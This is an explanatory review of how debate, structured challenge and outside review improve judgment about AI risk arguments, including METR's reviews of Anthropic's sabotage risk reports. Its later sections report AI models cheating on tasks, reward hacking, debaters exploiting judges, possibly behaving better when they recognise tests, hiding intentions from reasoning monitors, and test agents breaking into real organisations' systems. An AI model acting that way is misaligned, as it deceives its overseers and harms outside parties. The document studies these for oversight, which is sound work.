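Two studies suggest that more persuasive advocates make a judge more accurate when they face an opponent and less accurate when they don't. Khan and colleagues made language models more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. As debaters became more persuasive, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew and the judge became more accurate, but the judge became less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. Michael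 and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled human advocates. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% with a lone adviser, although neither change was clearly larger than chance would produce.

The cases that judges got wrong suggest why. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which a better debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistaken sessions with a lone adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it, and a more skilful adviser would hide it better.

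This is a good reply, but the evidence for it is narrow. Khan's test of persuasiveness used language models as judges, and the debaters could prove their quotations were real. Kenton and colleagues repeated it on more kinds of question and found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly. Arguing for the truth was also an advantage in their test, but it didn't clearly grow with skill. Dishonest debaters also become more skilful as honest ones do, and nobody has shown that the honest ones will always keep an advantage.

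Training could make the problem worse, because it rewards debaters for whatever wins. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 study, Kenton and others found that debate training led to less reward hacking (getting high marks without doing what the trainers wanted) than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Both studies concern AI judges, and the human experiments described here used models that had not been trained to win debates.

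Judges also make mistakes that exposing lies would not fix. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that how debaters frame truthful evidence can shape what a person believes, even when the person reaches the correct verdict. A judge might correctly decide that a company's safety test was valid but come away with a false impression of how much it covered.

### Questions with nothing to quote

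These experiments all use short questions with two possible answers, and the researchers know which is right. In the hidden-story experiments, the decisive evidence was also in a text that both debaters had read. Human debaters had to reveal only 3.5% of a story, on average, for judges to reach 84% accuracy. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

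An argument that an AI system could cause an unprecedented disaster may not rest on any such text. The two advocates may know the published research equally well without either knowing the answer. Debate then resembles a hidden profile in which nobody holds the decisive fact, and the judge learns which case is better argued. If debate helps only when the advocates can recognise the right answer better than the judge can, it may not help when both advocates are guessing.

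A long argument also gives a dishonest debater more places to hide an error. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater builds a case from many plausible steps, and the opponent is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Judges can't reasonably side with the opponent whenever this happens, because sound arguments can also be long and hard to check. Theorists have since proposed debate rules meant to reduce the problem, but the human experiments used questions too simple to test those rules.

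When questions have no agreed answers, researchers can record which side persuades a judge but can't measure whether the judge has become more accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which shares some authors with the 2026 study, had this limit because its debates were on subjective questions. Experiments on debates about AI risk would have the same limit if they asked judges only for a verdict on the whole argument.

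Parts of an argument can be checked even when the outcome can't. A safety report may claim that a model failed a dangerous task in every trial, and an opponent with access to the records could quote a trial in which it succeeded. Debate should work fairly well on that claim, because the judge can look at the quotation. It would work much less well on the claim that the trials resemble the situations the model will face after release, because the records can't show whether they do.

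## Which other methods improve judgment without outcome feedback?

People can write out the arguments against each answer themselves rather than relying on debaters, average their answers with other people's, or train in probability. None of these methods requires knowing the outcome of the question at hand. Researchers have tested all three on questions with known answers, but they have done so for few forms of adversarial review. The gains are mostly modest, and much of the evidence on training comes from people who were also getting feedback on other questions.

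### Considering the opposite

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they neglect the evidence against an answer they like. They had 73 volunteers answer ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and give the probability that each answer was right. For ten more questions, the volunteers first wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options. They received no feedback on their probabilities.

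Listing reasons cut overconfidence from 9 percentage points to 3, and the Brier score fell from 0.246 to 0.209. Besides p(1 − p), where p is now the share of right answers, and the penalty for poor calibration, the score includes a credit for resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to answers that turn out to be right:

- without reasons: 0.233 + 0.022 − 0.009 = 0.246
- with reasons: 0.221 + 0.005 − 0.018 ≈ 0.209

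All three parts improved, but only the improvement in calibration was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that people became more realistic about how often they were right. It is weaker evidence that they found more right answers or learned which answers to doubt.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing a contrary reason improved calibration, though 11 of the 66 people in that group wrote mostly supporting reasons despite the instructions. Writing one of each did not clearly help, and the contrary reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones. Review forms that ask for strengths and weaknesses together may have the same problem.

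People also made little use of the specific objections they raised. In the first experiment, their confidence in an answer correlated 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons they gave for it and 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowers confidence in general, but that people still decide which answers to trust based on the supporting reasons.

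In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters, Fernbach and colleagues compared asking people why a rejected option might be right with asking them what they didn't know. In one study, people answered eight questions with four options each. Some wrote two reasons for an option they had rejected, and others wrote two missing facts that would have helped them. In another study, 250 people answered two-option questions drawn at random from a very large set, so the researchers could not pick tricky ones. Neither procedure included feedback between questions.

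| Experiment | What people wrote | Right answers, without and with | Overconfidence in points, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat and colleagues, first | All reasons for and against | 62.9%, 66.9% | 9.1, 2.8 |
| Koriat and colleagues, second | One contrary reason | 63.8%, 65.3% | 7.4, 5.2 |
| Walters and colleagues, four options | Two reasons for a rejected answer | 37.6%, 44.2% | 23.5, 17.2 |
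| Walters and colleagues, four options | Two missing facts | 37.6%, 41.3% | 23.5, 15.5 |
| Walters and colleagues, random questions | Two reasons for a rejected answer | 63.5%, 62.6% | 4.5, 3.4 |
| Walters and colleagues, random questions | Two missing facts | 62.3%, 62.0% | 5.5, 0.8 |

The only significant gain in right answers came from the four-option questions, where arguing for a rejected option probably led some people to switch to it. This gain did not recur with the random questions. Walters and colleagues also overstate the accuracy reached in Koriat's experiment. They report that it rose to 69.7%, but the original table gives 66.9% for accuracy and 69.7% for average confidence.

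Asking about missing facts was the more reliable way to reduce overconfidence. With the random questions, it cut overconfidence from 15 points to 7 on subjects where people had been overconfident, such as the calories in food, and had no significant effect where they had been realistic or too cautious. A review should likewise lower confidence only where it is too high. However, the evidence that the two effects differ is borderline, and the untreated questions always came first, so practice may have contributed. Analysts can list only the gaps they know enough to recognise.

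Other experiments on considering the opposite measured bias instead of accuracy. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that it corrected bias better than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, both when they read new evidence on social issues and when they tested impressions of someone's personality. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found in three experiments that explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, could reduce bias. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports that a supplier's strong past record inflated its ratings, and that considering the opposite lowered some of them by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged.

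These results don't show that people reasoned better about the evidence. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a simpler explanation, that people with two possibilities in mind choose an answer between them. Choosing a middle answer, like the drop in confidence after a pre-mortem, helps only people who began overconfident.

### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

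Suppose a project will cost 100, and five people independently estimate 130, 90, 115, 85 and 105. Their estimates are off by 15 on average. The mean of the estimates is 105, which is off by only 5 because the high and low errors partly cancel.

Now suppose all five used the same inflated price list, which added 20 to every estimate. Their estimates miss by 25 on average, and the mean of those estimates, now 125, also misses by 25. Averaging gains nothing because all five estimates are wrong in the same direction.

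More generally, if b is the error that everyone shares and s is the typical size of each person's own independent error, the expected squared error of an average of n people is

b² + s²/n

With b = 10 and s = 20, one person typically misses by about 22, five people by 13 and fifty people by 10.4. Adding more people never brings the error below 10. This is why a few people usually provide most of the benefit, as groups of three did when researchers averaged the British analysts' answers to the tribe problem. It is also why averaging is a poor defence against a bad source. If several agencies had all believed Curveball, the average of their probabilities would have been wrong too.

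Discussion can turn one person's mistake into a shared one, so it is safer to collect estimates before people talk. But people who never talk can't correct one another's misunderstandings. The methods below try to get the benefits of both independent estimates and discussion.

### A second private estimate

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, usually aiming for agreement. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version in which participants also discuss their reasons. They don't have to agree, because the final answer is the average of their second private estimates.

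*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count on one reef. Seventy-six people, many of them marine scientists, gave a best estimate, a lower and upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The researchers rescaled each range to 80% confidence, so a bound 3 units from the best estimate at 60% confidence moved to 4 units away.

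The researchers then randomly split the participants into eight groups, showed each group its members' anonymous estimates, and circulated their comments by e-mail for ten days. Fifty-eight people completed the second round. It closed more than a month before anyone learned the answer to the first question, so outcomes could not have guided the revisions. Thirteen questions eventually had answers.

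To put the questions on one scale, the researchers set the lowest estimate anyone gave to 0 and the highest to 1. The error on a question was then

|log₁₀((x + 1) / (e + 1))|

where x is the true value and e is the estimate. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores about 0.30. In the first round, the median individual's error was 0.042 and the median group average's was 0.032. The second round cut the group figure to 0.027. Simply averaging the first answers therefore produced about twice the gain that discussion and revision added. These numbers are hard to translate into practical terms, partly because one wild estimate stretches the scale and makes everyone else look close.

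After the second round, the groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, up from 69%. When individuals changed a best estimate, they typically moved closer to the truth 67% of the time, but when the group averages changed, they moved closer only 52% of the time. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing anyone else's estimates, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. An average of all 58 people's estimates did no better than the typical group of five to nine.

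Discussion caught some plain mistakes. One participant changed an answer to the starfish question from 60 to 0.6 after looking at the data again. The true figure was 0.14. Another realised they had put the reef near the wrong town. The facilitator had invited people with unusually high or low estimates to explain their reasoning, which is a way to find authentic dissent without appointing a critic.

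The study gives little support to choosing reviewers by reputation. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. When asked to name experts, participants named 85 men and 37 women, yet the men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and the women's 81%. The gender difference needs confirmation because the women gave somewhat wider ranges and the researchers compared many characteristics.

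Other studies support the same conclusion. *Expert Status and Performance* reports that experts' average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in every one of its workshops, and that the group average did about as well as the best-regarded person or better in nearly all of them. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, found that IDEA performed well on geopolitical events compared with both a simple average and a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes. Geopolitical forecasters can learn from the news how earlier questions turned out, so this study is weaker evidence about judgment without outcome feedback than the one on the reef.

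*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* considers giving more weight to people who change their estimates after discussion, because earlier analyses found that people who did so often became more accurate or gave narrower ranges. Reviewers who knew about this rule might change their estimates just to get more weight.

### Training in probability and bias

In early training experiments, people reasoned better about the kind of problem they had practised but often didn't apply what they had learned to new kinds. The exceptions were long courses, such as statistics, and cases where people knew researchers were testing them.

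Training produced better results in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Researchers in the Good Judgment Project, which took part, randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of less than an hour, covering topics such as starting from base rates and averaging several estimates. Over the four years, their Brier scores were about 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. But everyone in the tournament saw scores as events were resolved. The training clearly added something to that feedback, but we can't tell from this experiment how much it would help people who never get feedback.

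The same problem affects debiasing games, computer games that lead players into biased decisions and then explain what went wrong. One game reduced measured bias by about a third immediately and by about a quarter two months later. Players learned from feedback on practice problems, though they got none on the test problems.

A field test of this kind of training followed 290 graduate students, some of whom happened to take it before an unannounced business case and some after. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who had already taken the training were 29% less likely to choose the solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. That is an impressive result for a single session, but going ahead was the wrong answer, so students would also have done better if the training had only made them more cautious.

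Some of these gains may not require feedback. Koriat and colleagues describe a study in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration after each session. Their overconfidence fell from 6 points to 2, almost entirely after the first round, but the improvement did not carry over to a task with different content. Volunteers in Koriat's own study improved by a similar amount just by writing down reasons, though the two studies are not strictly comparable.

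Asking people for more probabilities isn't a reliable substitute for training. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences and give a probability for every possible outcome before rating their confidence. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this usually made people more overconfident across ten studies, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

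### Combining these methods with adversarial review

Some organisations are trying to combine forecasting with structured challenge. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, RAND, May 2026) proposes adding probabilistic forecasting and carefully designed questions to the techniques analysts already use, including red team analysis and scenario planning. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by RAND's forecasting initiative and the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a five-step process that involves subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results, and concentrates on factors that are both important and uncertain.

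These proposals are reasonable, but the fact that two methods are compatible is not evidence that combining them will make analysts more accurate. An earlier RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), ran into the same difficulty. It tried out a way of evaluating such techniques, but relied on interviews with analysts and a qualitative assessment. Forecasting makes a better test possible because it produces numerical predictions that researchers can later score against events.

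In the best-supported group methods, people form a view before they hear anyone else's and state it as a number, and someone then combines the numbers by a fixed rule. Considering the opposite shares only the use of numbers, and its effect on accuracy is correspondingly less certain.

An adversarial review could adopt all three with little extra work. Before the meeting, each reviewer would privately write down the probability that each main step of the argument holds, the best reason it might fail, and what information is missing. The reviewers would then see one another's anonymous answers and start with the steps they disagree on most. An assigned critic could argue against any step that nobody had questioned. Finally, everyone would give a second private estimate. The experiments support parts of this procedure, but none tested it as a whole.

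The average should not replace the objections. Suppose nine of ten reviewers think a safety argument is 90% likely to be sound, while the tenth reports a fatal error and says 5%. The average is 81.5%, which looks like mild doubt about a good argument. If the error is real, the manager should reject the argument, but the average doesn't show that one reviewer can point to the faulty step. A second round of estimates helps only if the tenth reviewer has explained the error and the others have checked it. If all ten have missed the error, their estimates will agree closely, so close agreement is no evidence that the argument is sound.

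## What happened when arguments about AI risk were put to structured challenge?

Only a few groups have put arguments about AI risk through a structured challenge and published the results. In two projects, worried and unworried participants exchanged reasons for weeks or months and finished almost as far apart as they began. Outside reviewers of one company's safety reports found mistakes, and the company corrected some of them, but the reviewers accepted its main conclusions each time. We know how only a few of the claims turned out, so we can rarely say whether a change of mind was an improvement.

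### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The other 89 were experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics.

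Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of their own kind, moved to teams that mixed the two kinds, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, as well as reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament therefore included private numerical estimates and opponents who believed what they said, both of which had helped groups in earlier experiments.

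According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, the plan was for the two groups to converge, because the experts would supply knowledge and the superforecasters would supply skill at prediction. But they didn't. These were the median forecasts at the end:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
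| AI causes human extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction on the same definition, from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The median expert thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. If the gap existed because each group knew facts the other lacked, as in a hidden profile, months of discussion should have narrowed it. The gap could easily persist if both groups had the same facts but weighed them differently, or if they never studied each other's arguments closely. The tournament covered dozens of questions, so many participants may have spent little time on AI.

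### Scoring the short-term questions

The tournament also asked about events only a few years away. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

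| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecasts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but here it counts one source several times. The evidence is probably worth somewhat more than a single ratio and much less than 65.

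This is outcome feedback only on a related question. Someone can expect rapid progress in mathematics and still think that people will keep control of the systems that make it. A superforecaster who gave a low probability of disaster partly because AI seemed to be advancing slowly now has a reason to raise it, by an amount that depends on the rest of the argument. The institute also found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks, so we can't use the scores to decide which group to trust about extinction.

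### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It released the results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reported them in a journal. The project had 22 participants, so they could spend much more time on AI than people in the tournament had.

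Eleven participants were experts worried about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the dissent was authentic on both sides. Unlike the AI debate experiments, the project had no judge and no known answer. Each participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

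| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median fell by five points, but the median of 11 people is the sixth-highest estimate, so one or two revisions could have produced most of that drop. The researchers did not think either group had moved substantially towards the other.

The researchers considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. They found some evidence against the idea that participants had not engaged with the material or had misunderstood one another. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The sceptical and worried groups differed more in their longer-run expectations and general outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the rarity of threats that could wipe out a species as widespread as ours, and wanted strong evidence before moving far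 from that. The worried participants thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous enough to shift the burden of proof.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

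An answer can narrow the gap even though nobody expects their own view to shift in a particular direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried person puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the warning sign will appear, and would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. Her average is still 20%. A sceptic at 0.1% gives the sign a 10% chance, and would move to 0.5% with it and about 0.06% without it. If we split the difference and give the sign a 30% chance, the expected gap is

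0.3 × (25 − 0.5) + 0.7 × (15 − 0.06) ≈ 17.8 points

compared with 19.9 points now. Most of the narrowing comes from the worried person relaxing if the sign fails to appear. If the best questions people can find would close only a twentieth of the gap, then most of it depends on beliefs that no event before 2030 is likely to settle.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the median worried participant gave 40%. The collaboration therefore showed that much of the original disagreement was about how soon a disaster might happen and how severe it would be, which is useful to know when choosing policy for this century.

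Structured challenge did not produce a number that an official could use. Averaging the two groups' medians, 20% and 0.12%, doesn't produce one either, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. An official who adopted either would to some extent be choosing a side, and neither group would recognise the figure as its own view.

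### The reviewers of a six-step argument

Forecasters in the tournament could reach a number in any way they liked. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out an argument in steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022; first made public in April 2021), so that readers could see where they disagreed. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

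| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe versions that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
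| This grows until humanity permanently loses almost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft and published their reviews, with Carlsmith's replies, when the reviewers consented. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and people who worked on AI risk, and many gave their own probabilities for the steps. Their overall figures ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, gave 3.5%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, gave 65%.

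The highest figure is nearly four million times the lowest, partly because moderate differences on each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied, if they all run in the same direction. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% probability gets 53% overall, while 70% each gives 12% and 50% each gives under 2%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. He was also concerned that Carlsmith had made disaster depend on a chain of events that must all happen, when there may be many separate routes to it. Another reviewer thought it would be more natural to ask what has to go right. If a good future needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance that all six do is 26%. A breakdown that looks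 careful can therefore push the answer up or down depending on which outcome the author breaks into steps.

These reviews succeeded at raising objections. The reviewers disagreed mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and how likely a complete loss of control is, and the reviews include their arguments on those points. The spread of their estimates is a poor guide to expert opinion, however, because Open Philanthropy selected the reviewers and some already had well-known views. The reviewers also did not revise their estimates after reading one another's reviews, whereas forecasters in the tournament could.

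By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the risk to over 10%, at least double his original figure. AI systems had also improved in the intervening year, so we can't simply attribute the increase to the reviews. Since his estimate concerns 2070, nobody knows whether the change made it more accurate.

### Outside reviews of a developer's safety case

The reviews of reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are closer to what a safety regulator might require. The reviewers had access to unpublished evidence and could ask the company questions, and some of its claims were about checkable facts.

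*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in computer code or corrupting safety research. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

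METR's review took about two months. METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August 2025, sent objections, asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions and requested more evidence on five matters. Anthropic (2025) edited its report in response. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. Anthropic was plainly using the objections, although the count may also have fallen because reviewers accepted a wrong explanation.

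At least one of the changes made the report more accurate. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring systems check it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic could discover the mistake without waiting for a disaster because the answer was in its own records.

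Another mistake went undetected through an entire review. In early 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three had initially thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, and Anthropic had gone back to all five to clarify. METR warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five, but stated that all of them had changed their answers. When METR reviewed a related report that spring, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered the miscount significant and expected Anthropic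 to correct it.

The survey's design matters more than the miscount. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so the results would have been the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommended adding an option for less than 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, so a "no" to the survey question would not rule out the danger. A careful reader can spot that gap without knowing how the future turns out.

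Other objections were harder to settle. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in artificial situations designed to tempt a badly behaved model. METR thought the model could probably recognise some of these as tests and might behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also listed bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

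Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had problems with its method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that the other experiments also contained mistakes.

### Why the conclusions stayed the same

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews. It never used its "critical" label, which is for issues severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the conclusion.

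The reviewers agreed because of evidence from outside the reports, not because they found the arguments convincing. In the spring 2026 review, METR said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science. Similarly, in its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident.

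The reviewers were right to judge the argument separately from its conclusion, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But for their final judgment they relied on the fact that nothing terrible had visibly happened, which is a weak form of outcome feedback. They had this evidence only because Anthropic had released the model before the reviews were finished. Reviewers who had to approve a model before its release would not have it.

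The reviewers' independence also had limits. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and in 2026 Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the reviews. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only wording METR changed at this stage concerned confidential details about training. For the 2025 review, METR planned to interview employees separately to check the company's answers, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of the company's claims on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to deceive it. It could recommend changes but had no power to insist on them. Banking supervisors would consider that power part of effective challenge.

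METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a broader approach. It assesses the risks from several developers' use of AI inside their own companies, and those companies had no right to approve the report. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The same pattern appeared when outside researchers examined Anthropic's evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, could not replace the rare expertise needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. Working only from the public evidence, they agreed that it probably could not. But they objected that the finding depended on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that the human participants in one test seemed to have received two to ten times the model's resources. They were also concerned that Anthropic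 had not disclosed any independent assessment of these risks.

### When events supplied a check

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Earlier that month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

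These incidents are relevant to some of the reasons people had for feeling reassured, but they did not disprove the assurances that METR had reviewed. Those assurances were that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and the incidents involved different models and caused no catastrophe.

One of those reasons was the lack of known incidents. Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, but the public didn't hear about them until the end of July, so an outsider checking in May or June would have found no record of them. In 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing. This is one of the very rare cases in which events have supported a reviewer's objection to an argument about AI risk.

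METR's concern about cheating also looks more reasonable now. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR examined the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The attack involved another company's models, so it can't show that METR was right about Opus 4.6, but it does show that trying to learn how it will be scored, which might seem harmless in a test, can lead a model to attack other people's computers.

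Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview had described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It cited recent cyber incidents, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Anthropic had also developed a more capable model by then, so the incidents may explain only part of the change. No outside review had changed the company's conclusion as much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have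 requested an external review but had not.

The August report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards that was unrelated to a model's goals. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations that went through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. METR's reviewers were not looking for this, because their reviews concerned sabotage and automated research. A reviewer who read Anthropic's safety case on biological weapons would have had little reason to object to the claim that the filters were in place, because they ran on most traffic. Finding the gap required checking which conversations passed through the filters.

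## How much should a review that finds no error raise confidence in an AI risk argument?

METR's agreement with Anthropic should reassure us more if METR usually objects to arguments that rest on serious mistakes and rarely objects to sound ones. No published study seems to have measured how often reviewers do either with arguments about AI risk. In other fields, reviewers miss many errors, including some they could easily have checked, and AI risk arguments have features that should make errors harder to find. A review in which nobody raises an objection serious enough to reject the argument is therefore usually only a modest reason for confidence.

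### What banking supervisors mean by effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, set prices and estimate potential losses, so their supervisors have long had to decide what counts as a proper review. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, often called SR 11-7. They defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes.

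The agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they didn't build the model and have no stake in its approval. They also need the technical knowledge to criticise it and enough standing that someone acts on what they find. To judge reviewers' influence, the agencies suggested looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, after a review.

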